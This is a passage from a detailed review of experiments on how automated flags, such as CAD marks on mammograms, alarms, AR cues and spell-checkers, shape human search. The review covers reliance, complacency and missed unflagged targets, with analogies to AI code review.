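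People in the unreliable group used the flags. When the circle was on the T, they found it in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for people with no flags and 1.5 seconds for the reliable group. So they tended to check the flagged letter first, and if it was an L, they searched the rest of the display as thoroughly as anyone else. Checking the flags first, as the search theory recommends, did not by itself cause the loss.

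In the two flag groups, every display with a T had a flag somewhere, because Moher and colleagues wanted as many misplaced flags as they could get. The 42% therefore applies to displays where the aid both missed the T and flagged something else. The experiment did not measure how many Ts these people would have missed on displays with no flag at all, which is the situation a programmer faces when an AI reviewer passes a whole file without comment.

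People could also have learned from the pattern that no flag meant no target, but they seem not to have noticed. When asked at the end how often a T had appeared on displays without a flag, the reliable group answered 18% on average and the unreliable group 27%. The correct answer was 0%. They were also no more accurate on those displays than people who never saw flags.

These answers are some of the few direct measurements of what people think a missing flag means, and they don't suggest that people took it as proof that there was no T. The reliable group's answer would have been close to right for an ordinary aid. Some displays had a flag on the wrong letter and a T elsewhere. If those displays had had no flag, and nothing else had changed, a fifth of the displays without flags would have contained a T.

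### How often the flags must be right

The break-even formula from the previous section uses three measured detection rates to give the hit rate at which an aid neither helps nor harms. That rate is (81 − 56) / (97 − 56), or 61%, for the first experiment by Drew and colleagues, and (63 − 42) / (89 − 42), or 45%, for the reliable flags in the newer experiment. Both aids flagged 75% of the targets, so both helped on balance.

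The 45% is not a minimum standard for a new aid. With the reliable group's detection rates, the formula predicts that people using flags that find only 25% of the targets would find 54% of all Ts, well below the 63% they find alone. When Moher and colleagues tested such flags, people found 67%. They had stopped neglecting the unflagged letters, so the 42% no longer applied.

The seriousness of the missed targets also matters, as it did in the document example. In the first letter experiment, out of every 100 Ts, the marks helped observers find about 12 that they would otherwise have missed and made them miss about 6 that they would otherwise have found. An aid with these numbers does more harm than good if the targets it misses are more than about twice as serious as those it flags. For the reliable flags in the newer experiment, the threshold is about 3.7 times as serious.

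### Whether it was sensible to stop early

People who searched less after a usually reliable flag marked the wrong place may have been complacent, or may have been responding sensibly to the information it provided. The numbers in the design make it possible to check which.

Of the 300 displays, 100 contained a T. In the reliable group, the flag was on the T in 75 of these and on an L in the other 25. It was also on an L in 100 of the displays without a T. So of the 125 displays with the flag on an L, 25 (20%) contained a T somewhere else. In the unreliable group, it was 75 of 175 (43%). People without flags started every search with a 33% chance that there was a T, so finding the flag on an L made a T less likely than that in the reliable group and more likely in the unreliable group.

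Moher and colleagues give different figures, 12.5% and 37.5%, for how often the flag was on an L while a T was elsewhere. These are 25 and 75 of all 200 displays with a flag, including those where the flag was on the T. Someone who has already looked at the flagged letter and seen an L needs the larger figures.

The difference affects how accurate the participants seem. When asked how likely it was that a T was elsewhere if the flag was on an L, the reliable group said 23% on average and the unreliable group 37%. The reliable group's estimate is almost double the published figure. But both groups were within about six points of 20% and 43% respectively, which is good for people who had to work out the chances from experience.

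| | Chance of a T, once the flagged letter is an L | Participants' estimate | Ts they found | Chance that a T remained after they answered "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 33% | – | 63% | 16% |
| Reliable flags | 20% | 23% | 42% | 13% |
| Unreliable flags | 43% | 37% | 62% | 22% |

The last column shows how much risk of missing a T people accepted when they stopped searching. It follows by Bayes' rule from the chance of a T and the share of Ts found, ignoring the few displays on which people reported a T that wasn't there. The reliable group searched less, but they also had fewer Ts to find, and they accepted slightly less risk than the 16% accepted by people without flags. If they had also accepted 16%, they could have stopped even sooner and found only 26% of the Ts.

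By this standard the unreliable group made the bigger mistake. Given their misplaced flags, they should have searched harder than people without flags. They would have had to find 75% of the Ts to get down to the same 16%, but they found 62%. Moher and colleagues are right to suggest that it was rational for this group to keep searching, but they searched only as much as they would have anyway.

The comparison is rough. It assumes that people miss Ts only because they stop too soon, but even people with a flag directly on the T missed it 11% of the time. It also treats the risk of a miss that people without flags accepted as the right amount. They missed more than a third of the Ts, so that standard may be too lax for any search that matters. Still, the comparison shows that the miss rate for unflagged Ts can rise by 21 points without anybody trusting the flags too much.

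People with reliable flags took an average of about 2.9 seconds on each display they answered correctly, compared with about 4.0 seconds for people without flags. Moher and colleagues point out that the group with reliable flags could have searched the unflagged letters more thoroughly just by taking more time. If they had spent the saved second on those letters and found as many of the unflagged Ts as people without flags did, they would have found about 82% of all Ts instead of 78%. An online participant with 300 displays to get through has little reason to take that extra time, while a radiologist has more.

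### Where the time goes

In both letter experiments, a flag could make people miss unflagged targets, but in different ways. Drew and colleagues found that marks narrowed attention. Observers spent more of their search time on the marked places and less on everything else, with no sign that they searched for less time overall. In the newer experiment, people with reliable flags quit early, ending the search about a second sooner.

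The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In the older experiment, one L in ten was marked, so a display could have several marks, and observers had to check each. This could have used up the time they saved by neglecting the unmarked letters. The newer experiment never showed more than one circle, which people could check quickly. Equal total search time therefore doesn't show that people searched the unmarked letters as thoroughly as they would have without marks, and the eye tracking suggests they didn't. Moher and colleagues add that search time was not the focus of the older study. Reviewing a file with 47 flags is more like the older experiment, while reviewing one with a single flag is more like the newer one.

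It is harder to tell whether people quit early because they have learned how reliable the flags are or because a bright red circle has that effect on anyone. In an experiment that Moher published in 2020, a conspicuous object that was never the target still led people to give up sooner and miss more, even though they could not have learned to rely on it. That suggests an automatic effect, but such an effect should also have appeared with the unreliable circles, and it didn't. Moher and colleagues note that people had no reason to start their search at the irrelevant object, whereas even an unreliable circle was a reasonable place to start.

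The "absent" times in the reliable group seem to reflect both effects. Even when a display had no circle, these people answered about 0.8 seconds faster than people without flags. There was no circle to react to, so they must have settled into a quicker habit, which fits what they had learned about the aid. They were another quarter of a second faster when there was a circle on an L. Their beliefs don't explain this extra speed, because they thought a T was a little more likely on those displays (23%) than on displays with no circle (18%), which should have made them search longer. Perhaps the circle got them started sooner, or dismissing it made them feel they had finished.

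The habit seems to form quickly. In the first 30 displays after practice, the reliable group found only 48% of the Ts when the flag was on an L, while people without flags found 65%. This exploratory analysis included two or three such displays per person, and Moher and colleagues treat the result as a hint. Habits can also persist after the conditions that formed them change. In a 2012 experiment by Russell and Kunar, people gave up sooner on displays with no flag than on displays with a misplaced one, the reverse of the newer result. Most of the displays came from a condition in which only 2% contained a target. The pattern stayed the same when people then searched displays where targets were common, and Moher and colleagues think they were still applying what they had learned when targets were rare.

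Eye tracking in the newer design would help settle the matter, since it could distinguish people who skip the unflagged letters from people who look at them too briefly. Few studies outside the laboratory have measured this either. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, researchers have often reported how computer aids change accuracy and reading time, but seldom how they change where people look.

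### Cues in augmented reality

Augmented-reality headsets can now place a marker on a real object and keep it there as the wearer turns, which Yeh's virtual-reality room imitated. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), by Warden, Wickens and colleagues, tested such cues on students looking for a particular toy-brick object among 48 in a room. The students saw a picture of the object for five seconds, then searched unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing at the object, a small map showing its position, or the picture kept in view as an icon.

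The cue was always right for half of the 56 students. For the other half, it was wrong on 17% of the searches, and the experimenters warned them that this could happen. On those searches, the cue led to a lookalike that differed from the real object in two features, such as a color and a shape. The real object was not in the room, so the right answer was that it was absent.

Students picked the correct object 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the icon, accuracy fell from 80% when it was right to 43% when it was wrong. (The article also gives the 43% figure as 57%, but 43% fits the error rates it reports elsewhere.) Without any cue, students were right about 65% of the time. When the map was wrong, students did about as badly as they did with a wrong arrow.

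The arrow was the best of the three cues when it was right, saving about ten seconds a search, and among the worst when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues explain that people could compare the object in front of them with the icon's picture, but with the arrow they had to rely on memory, which made a lookalike convincing. They did not trust the cues completely, since they took longer to answer when the cue was wrong. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between arrow and icon is very large.

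This experiment tests compliance with a false alarm. It can't measure how often people miss targets in unflagged regions, because there was never a target anywhere else. It is still relevant because a person who accepts the lookalike stops searching, and would have missed a real target on the other side of the room. Warden and colleagues describe a study with soldiers in which the same trade-off appeared with cues that were right 85% of the time. Correct cues helped more on a headset than on a handheld display, but cues that pointed to something harmless also misled people more on the headset.

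Warden's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, returned to Yeh and colleagues' original question. In three experiments, people looked for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a rarer, more important target that never had a cue. They searched a wide desktop display, then a scene through an augmented-reality headset, then a virtual environment that they moved through. Cues made the search more efficient in all three, and people tended to follow the cues even when they were wrong, slightly more so when two cues pointed the same way. But for the important target without a cue, Warden found only a trend toward more misses. It is therefore less certain that cues make people miss uncued targets in moving, realistic scenes than in the still displays of the letter experiments.

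## Experiments that vary the aid's misses and its false alarms

In Moher and colleagues' letter experiment, the reliable flags marked more of the targets than the unreliable flags did and marked the wrong letter less often, so the experiment can't show which difference changed how people searched. Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms have varied misses and false alarms separately, because setting an alarm's threshold involves a trade-off between them.

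### What each kind of error should do

Under Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, false alarms should erode compliance and misses should erode reliance. The decision to act on a flag should depend on how often flags are right, and the decision to leave unflagged material alone should depend on how often that material is sound. According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, a sensible person's trust in flags and trust in unflagged material should not depend on each other.

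The code example from the search calculations mostly agrees. If the AI reviewer's false-alarm rate doubles from 10% to 20% while its hit rate stays at 75%, the chance that a flagged line contains an error falls from 16% to 9%, but the error rate in the unflagged lines rises only from 0.7% to 0.8%. If the hit rate falls from 75% to 50% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the error rate in the unflagged lines doubles to 1.4%. The chance that a flag is right also falls, to 11%, because the aid flags fewer real errors but just as many error-free lines. So when errors are rare, misses give the programmer some reason to doubt the flags as well.

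People may not reason this way. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, the experiment that led Meyer to the distinction, students found worthless warnings especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warnings with the information the students were judging. Most attention-directing aids combine the two by drawing the flag on the line of code or the patch of the image itself.

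### Aids that make only one kind of error

Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had people fly a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert to signal a system failure. When the aid missed more failures, people did worse on the other tasks, as they would if they had to keep checking the gauges themselves. False alarms made people worse at handling the failures, as Meyer's account predicts, but seemed to make them worse at the other tasks too. The effect on the other tasks was weak, and Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

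In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the study with an eye tracker. Pilots whose aid often gave false alarms spent more time looking at the gauges and less at their other tasks. If false alarms affected only compliance, these pilots would have looked at the gauges only when an alert sounded. Both experiments had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

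Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which they published as a journal article the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while they watched a gauge. Reading the gauge took some arithmetic, such as working out whether a value was within 800 of 5,500. Each student completed 80 test trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. A quarter of the students had no aid. For the others, a synthesized voice announced failures, and the experimenters told them beforehand whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made.

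| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the aid announced, of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms, in 40 trials without a failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' d-prime for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The aid's misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its correct alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid, and they agreed with every one. When the aid was silent, they checked the gauge and accepted only 5% of its misses, but this checking worsened their control of the ball.

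False alarms affected what students did both when the aid sounded an alarm and when it was silent. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Their average tracking error before any alarm was 243, compared with between 98 and 131 for students with no aid or a perfect one, even though their aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge while it was silent. Students whose aid missed failures averaged 182, which was not reliably different from 243.

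Students might have looked at the gauge early because the voice spoke on 72 of the 80 trials, so they would almost always need the reading within seconds. Dixon and colleagues pointed out that an early look should have made the students' decisions faster, but their decisions were slower. They suggested instead that frequent alarms might keep drawing attention to the gauge, or that people might notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the aid is unreliable in general.

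Both imperfect aids also performed much worse than unaided students. Each was right on 48 of 80 trials, for a d-prime of about 1.4, compared with 3.03 for the unaided students. Anyone using such an aid would do best to ignore it, but the students whose aid gave false alarms agreed with about a third of them. Real aids are often more accurate than this, so the experiment is better evidence of which behaviors each type of error can affect than of how large the effects will be in practice.

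### Why false alarms affect reliance

If false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more easily, the difference should disappear when both errors are equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students, who saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and then said whether it contained a 3. Before each image, a red cue predicted a 3 and a green cue predicted no 3, so the aid gave a cue every time. After every answer, the students learned whether they had been right.

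In two groups, a green cue was right 90% of the time, while a red cue was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. The red cue's accuracy was irrelevant to whether students should trust a green cue, but only students in the 95% group became more willing to answer "no 3" after a green cue than they were without cues. In the other two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time and the green cue's accuracy differed between the groups. This made no reliable difference to how students responded to red cues.

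The asymmetry therefore remained when both errors were equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay closer attention to what happens after an alert, or that they fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm and so stop relying on an aid at any sign of trouble. They cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey, in which a few misses by the aid reduced reliance, but compliance fell only after a larger drop in the accuracy of alarms.

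In an experiment that Rice published in 2009, people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that tended either to miss them or to give false alarms. As Meyer's account predicts, misses mainly reduced reliance and false alarms mainly reduced compliance, but each also reduced the other behavior somewhat. A later experiment by Rice and McCarley found that false alarms reduced reliance less when the aid did not display them as explicit messages. The effect of an error seems to depend partly on how noticeable it is.

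Wiczorek and colleagues' students also relied on the cues too little. In the last block, their d-prime was 1.46 with the poorer aids and 2.39 with the better ones. Following the cues alone would have given 1.93 and 3.03. People who get feedback after every answer and have only one task may trust an aid less than they should. The classic experiment on complacency found that people with more to do trusted an aid too much.

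### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied an aid's hit rate and whether it changed over time. Forty people each flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

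After about 20 minutes, people whose aid had constant reliability detected far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose aid's reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They also found that people whose only task was to monitor the system detected the misses very efficiently, regardless of the aid's reliability.

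*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), bases its explanation on this last result. The review links complacency to *automation bias*, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own judgment. Automation bias can lead people to overlook something the aid didn't flag (an omission error) or to act on a wrong flag (a commission error). Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both complacency and automation bias depend on how people allocate attention. Both experts and beginners show complacency, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either. If carelessness were the only cause, warnings would probably help more.

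Flags made people in the letter experiments miss targets even though they had only one task. A programmer with nothing else to do may therefore be at risk too, although the explanation at first seems to suggest otherwise. The difference may be that the parts of a large display compete for attention even within a single task. Someone searching a mammogram or a 400-line file has to divide their time between the flagged places and everything else, whereas someone watching one set of instruments doesn't have to choose where to look.

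The objection that researchers call people complacent without first working out how much they should check also applies here. The people with the changing aid caught more malfunctions, but they might have been checking too much and neglecting the steering and the fuel. The sampling model described earlier calculates how much people should check in a similar flight simulation, and it supports calling people with a constant, highly reliable aid complacent.

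The design also allows a rough check without a model. Some people had an aid whose reliability was constantly low. Someone weighing effort against risk would check that aid more than one that was good half of the time. If the people with the constantly poor aid caught fewer of its misses than those whose aid kept changing, weighing effort against risk can't explain the difference. The published summary result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because it combines the low and high constant groups.

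People may check too little for reasons other than trusting the aid too much. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) question the usual explanation that people over-rely on the aid. Gadala and colleagues draw on that work to warn that researchers who define automation bias as complacency may overlook its other causes. Several of those causes involve the aid's false alarms.

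### How false flags lead to misses elsewhere

In the gauge experiment, false alarms made people check more when the aid gave no alarm. If the same happened with images or code, more false flags would make people read the unflagged parts more carefully and miss fewer errors there, but experiments with mammograms suggest the opposite.

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), seven radiologists read 209 digitized mammograms from 120 cases. The images contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The radiologists read the images without flags and with four versions of an aid, which caught either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed an average of either 0.5 or 2 false flags per image.

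The best version of the aid, with the higher hit rate and fewer false flags, clearly improved the radiologists' performance, which declined as the aid got worse. False flags did more to impair detection of masses, and a lower hit rate did more to impair detection of the clusters. As hit rate and accuracy fell, the radiologists also missed more of the abnormalities in unflagged areas. All seven radiologists showed the same trends.

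Gadala and colleagues describe this as an effect of false flags, but the hit rate also varied, and that changes which abnormalities go unflagged. An aid that catches 90% of abnormalities probably misses mostly faint ones, while an aid that catches 50% also misses some obvious ones. A fair test has to change the number of false flags while keeping the unflagged abnormalities the same.

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) came closer to this, but tested only one radiologist. The radiologist ignored every flagged region and searched only the rest of each image. The aid had the same four combinations of hit rate and false flags. Increasing the false flags from 0.5 to 2 per image reduced the share of unflagged abnormalities the radiologist found. Across the four versions, that share was between 43% and 60%, compared with 76% of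 all abnormalities when the images had no flags. The drop from 76% probably overstates how much the flags reduced detection in unflagged areas, because the abnormalities the aid missed may have been harder to see. At the 90% hit rate, there were also only about ten unflagged abnormalities to find.

The gauge and mammogram experiments probably give different results because a false alarm on a single gauge leads people to check the place where a missed failure would also appear, while a false flag on a mammogram leads them to one patch of the image when the missed cancer is in another. Code review is like the mammogram in this respect.

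Checking false flags takes time that people could spend on the rest of the material. For the programmer with 40 minutes and 400 lines, using an aid with a 75% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the best division of time finds 21% of the errors the aid missed. If only the false-alarm rate changes, doubling to 20%, the aid flags about 86 lines instead of 47. Each flag is now worth less time, but together they take up 34 of the 40 minutes before any unflagged line is worth reading. Even with no loss of trust or vigilance, the programmer then finds only 8% of the errors the aid missed, and 92% of the flagged ones instead of 97%.

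A false flag can also end the search if the reader believes it. A radiologist who mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumor may then miss a real one, because people who have found one target are more likely to miss another in the same image. Researchers call these "subsequent search misses", and Gadala and colleagues list them among the ways false alarms can increase misses. A code reviewer who finds a plausible bug at the first flag may similarly send the change back without reading the rest, which does less harm if the next version gets a full review.

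People may also discount true flags. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the computer's flags. Most of these rejections must have been correct, since such aids produce many more false flags than true ones. But radiologists who are used to rejecting flags can reject true ones as well. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* reports on a study with about two false flags per case. The radiologists correctly ignored most of the 600 false flags, but they would have missed fewer cancers if they had followed the computer's correct advice more often.

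The gauge experiment suggests that discounting an aid's alarms slows people down before it reduces detection. Students whose aid gave many false alarms still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, compared with 100% for students whose aid had misses. They were much slower to agree, however, and on a long document or image that delay would leave less time to check unflagged material.

If an aid often flags a harmless feature in the same place, people may learn to dismiss that place and miss a real target there. But Gadala and colleagues point out that a false flag on something that closely resembles a target can be useful, because it shows people what the aid looks for. A programmer who sees the aid flag a harmless but unusual loop learns that it examines loops, though not whether it would catch a missing permission check.

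### Choosing a threshold for real people

Misses and false alarms do different harm, and a single threshold for balancing them is unlikely to suit everybody. In Gadala and colleagues' spell-checker experiment, the better of two settings depended on the editor and the text. The 47 participants each edited four passages of about 650 words, with six minutes for an easy passage and nine for a difficult one. The spell checker highlighted suspect words in red but suggested no corrections. The experimenters warned participants that it made both kinds of error.

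| Easy passage | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or misused words flagged, of 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Correct words flagged | 9 | 3 |
| Total mistakes by the spell checker | 9 | 9 |
| Errors left after editing, on average | 6.8 | 7.5 |

On average, the setting made little difference. Participants left 6.8 errors in the easy passages with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the strict one. In the difficult passages, they left 11.6 and 12.0 respectively. These totals include mistakes that participants introduced into correct words. The averages for the easy passages are close because, as described earlier, the better and weaker editors did best with opposite settings.

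The evidence that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together is stronger than the evidence for ability alone. Three of the four tests of the combined effect were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Gadala and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect as large as one in an earlier spell-checker study by Galletta and colleagues, but they could have missed smaller effects. They suggest that some words in the difficult passages were too hard even for the better editors, who couldn't tell whether a flag on them was right.

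The experiment can't show how the threshold affects detection of unflagged errors. The sensitive setting flagged every error, so there were no unflagged errors to miss, and no group worked without a spell checker. Most of the sensitive setting's flags were correct (13 of 22 on an easy passage), so false alarms took up much less of people's time than they do with the aids for mammograms. With an aid whose flags are nearly all wrong, far more people might do better with the strict setting.

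Letting people choose their own setting would not have helped, since the 35 participants who had a preference chose no better than chance. Neither the better spellers nor those for whom the settings made a large difference chose any better. The paper cites three earlier experiments with adjustable aids. In one, people moved the threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In another, they moved it the wrong way about 30% of the time. In the third, their choices led to less accurate decisions than a fixed setting did.

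Gadala and colleagues recommend testing each aid on typical tasks with the people who will use it, then using the results to set its threshold. For an AI code reviewer, this would mean planting known errors in real code changes, including some the aid misses, and counting the errors programmers find at each setting. A test that counted only the aid's own mistakes would have given the two spell-checker settings equal scores.

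### The effect of each error rate

The table shows the effect of raising one rate while the other stays the same. "Mixed" means that experiments disagree, or that they agree but also changed something else.

| | Detection of flagged errors | Detection of unflagged errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate | Mixed: little change in most experiments, though Rice found that misses also reduce compliance | Mixed: people check less when an aid seldom misses, but radiologists missed fewer unflagged abnormalities with a better aid | Well supported: people spend less time checking when the aid is silent |
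| Higher false-alarm rate | Well supported: people doubt correct flags and respond more slowly | Mixed: it fell with mammograms, but people watching a single gauge checked it more | Untested for a whole search, though people take longer over each alarm |

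## Medical images and baggage: screening studies and clinic records

In UK breast screening, fewer than one mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer. A radiologist who misses one may not find out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, up to three years later. This makes it hard to study how flags affect radiologists at work. Researchers can train novices to search thousands of images with planted cancers, ask professionals to read a test set with and without an aid, or compare the records of clinics that do and don't use one. The more closely a study resembles real screening, the harder it is to find out what happened in the unflagged regions.

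### Novices searching for rare cancers

Kunar, Watson and colleagues tested novices in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* because radiologists rarely have time for the thousands of images that an experiment on rare cancers requires. Each of the five experiments had 24 participants, who learned to recognize tumors that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. In the first experiment, participants had no aid and all looked for the same tumor. They missed it 0.7% of the time when half of the images contained it and 10.2% of the time when only 2% did.

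The second experiment added an aid that drew a red box on some images. Participants viewed 5,000 mammograms over five sessions, and 100 contained the tumor. Of those 100 images, 60 had a box around the tumor, 20 had a box elsewhere in the breast, and 20 had no box. A box also appeared on 24% of the images without a tumor. The experimenters told participants that the box would probably mark the tumor if there was one, but that it could be missing or in the wrong place.

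Radiologists don't know in advance what a tumor will look like, so the later experiments used four different cancers and four benign masses. Participants said whether they saw a mass and, if so, whether it was cancer. The "no aid" figures in the table come from separate groups of participants.

| | No aid | Flag on the cancer | Flag elsewhere | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed: one known cancer, in 2% of images | 10% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
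| Cancers missed: varied masses, cancer in 2% of images | 20% | 3% | 24% | 16% |
| Cancers missed: varied masses, cancer in 25% of images | 9% | 3% | 18% | 15% |
| False alarms: one known cancer, in 2% of images | 0.2% | – | 3% | 2% |
| False alarms: varied masses, cancer in 2% of images | 13% | – | 47% | 32% |
| False alarms: varied masses, cancer in 25% of images | 11% | – | 11% | 7% |

In all three versions, people missed fewer cancers when the flag was on the cancer and more when it was elsewhere. With one known cancer, the aid didn't help overall: across the three kinds of image, people with flags missed 11.5% of the cancers, slightly more than the 10.2% missed by people without an aid. By the break-even formula, an aid with these detection rates would have to flag about 69% of the cancers to be worth using, and this one flagged 60%. The comparison with unaided people is imperfect because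 the people with the aid searched five times as many images and may have grown more bored.

These participants missed the tumor most often when the image had no flag, but those images were also the least likely to contain one. Of the 3,750 images without a flag, 20 contained a tumor (0.5%), compared with 20 of the 1,190 images that had a flag on harmless tissue and a tumor somewhere else (1.7%). Participants seem to have responded to that difference. Moher and colleagues' letter experiment could not test for this effect.

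With varied masses and rare cancers, people with the aid were worse at telling unflagged images with a cancer from unflagged images without one. Their d-prime on these images, calculated from the group averages, was about 1.4, compared with 2.0 for people without the aid. They missed 16% of the cancers on unflagged images, compared with 20% without the aid, but they had also become more willing to report a mass whether or not there was one. They reported a mass on 32% of the unflagged images that had none, compared with 13% without the aid. When cancers were common, false alarms did not rise in this way, and people with the aid missed clearly more of the unflagged cancers than people without it.

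A radiologist who detects a cancer but dismisses it as benign has still missed it. When cancers were rare and the flag was in the wrong place, participants detected 76% of the cancers but recognized only about 60% of those as cancer, so they both detected and recognized about 45%. People without an aid detected 80% and recognized 82% of those, or about 66% overall. Participants with a misplaced flag therefore did about 20 percentage points worse on the two steps combined, compared with four points worse on detection alone. Kunar and colleagues suggest that participants came to believe the flag could tell cancers from benign masses, and so took any unflagged mass to be benign.

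These participants had little training and nothing at stake, and the researchers chose tumors that were easy to recognize once someone looked at them. Kunar and colleagues accept that experienced radiologists may be less easily misled. *The message matters* (2024) cites later work by Kunar in which how an aid presented its flags affected how many cancers people found, so the size of the effect depends partly on the display.

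### Professionals and the cancers an aid misses

The British trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed had found no significant difference on average between reading with and without an aid. The aid missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how professionals deal with an aid's misses. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed. On 11 of those 20, the aid had flagged only harmless places, and on the other nine it had flagged nothing.

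Twenty professionals who had taken part in the trial read the new cases with the aid. The researchers kept the set as similar as possible to the earlier sets and did not mention that the aid would do much worse. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. The researchers then asked 19 other professionals to read the cases without the aid, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

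| | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly flagged | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, flags only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no flags | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false flags | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no flags | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers afterwards with the locations marked, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the 30 probably weren't visible on the films. Excluding those six, when the aid flagged nothing, readers found 33% of the cancers with the aid and 54% without it. When it flagged only other areas, they found 55% with the aid and 67% without it.

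The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the aid also did nine points worse on the correctly flagged cancers, although the difference was not statistically significant. A correct flag is unlikely to cause a miss, so the groups probably differed in skill or in how readily they recalled women. Subtracting those nine points from the other gaps, as a rough correction, leaves readers with the aid about 16 points worse on cancers with no flags and four points worse on cancers with flags only elsewhere. They were also slightly better at clearing women without cancer, which suggests that some of them had become more reluctant to recall anyone.

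The readers didn't seem to notice that the aid had become worse. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four of those thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five found the flags more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. In the trial's sets of 60 cases, between one in twelve and one in four unflagged cases were cancers, compared with one in three in the new set. Readers were still judging unflagged cases by their earlier experience with the aid, though those cases were now more likely to be cancers.

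### The same readers with and without flags

The British trial allows a fairer comparison because every reader saw every case with and without the aid. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious place. They traced the aid's flags and the true location of each cancer onto a transparency, laid it over the forms, and recorded which marks coincided. The database covered 2,889 readings of 59 cancers. The analysis of flags used the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, which contained 82 cancerous features. The aid had correctly flagged 48 of these features.

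With the aid, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a correctly flagged feature suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to judge an unflagged one suspicious. The two effects almost cancelled out, which explains how the original trial could find no average effect even though readers were responding to the flags. False flags had a larger effect than correct ones, making readers 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless place suspicious.

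The forms also showed that in about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with one of these cancers, the reader had not identified the cancer and was suspicious of something else in the image. Most studies would count those decisions as correct, which makes readers look better at finding cancers than they are. The share was the same with and without the aid, so it doesn't bias the comparison between the two.

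*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a similar result from a 2006 study by Taplin and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With the aid, the radiologists found more of the visible cancers that it flagged and fewer of the ones it didn't. An article in Patient Care that appears to describe the same study gives figures for cancers diagnosed within a year. Radiologists found 83.1% of the flagged cancers with the aid and 82.7% without it, and 30.1% of the unflagged ones with the aid and 37.4% without it.

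The aid lowered detection of unflagged cancers by 7.3 points and raised detection of flagged cancers by only 0.4 points. If these differences are right, the aid would have to flag about 95% of the cancers for the gain to offset the loss. The exact threshold is uncertain because the gain is so close to zero. Still, if an aid mostly flags cancers that radiologists would have noticed anyway, even a small drop in detection of the others can outweigh its benefit.

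The drops in detection of unflagged targets in these two studies, about four and seven points, are much smaller than the 21 to 25 points in the letter experiments. The procedure may partly explain the difference. In the British trial, readers were supposed to examine the films in the usual way before they looked at the flags, which were on a separate paper printout. People searching for letters saw the flags from the start.

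### Why able readers lost most

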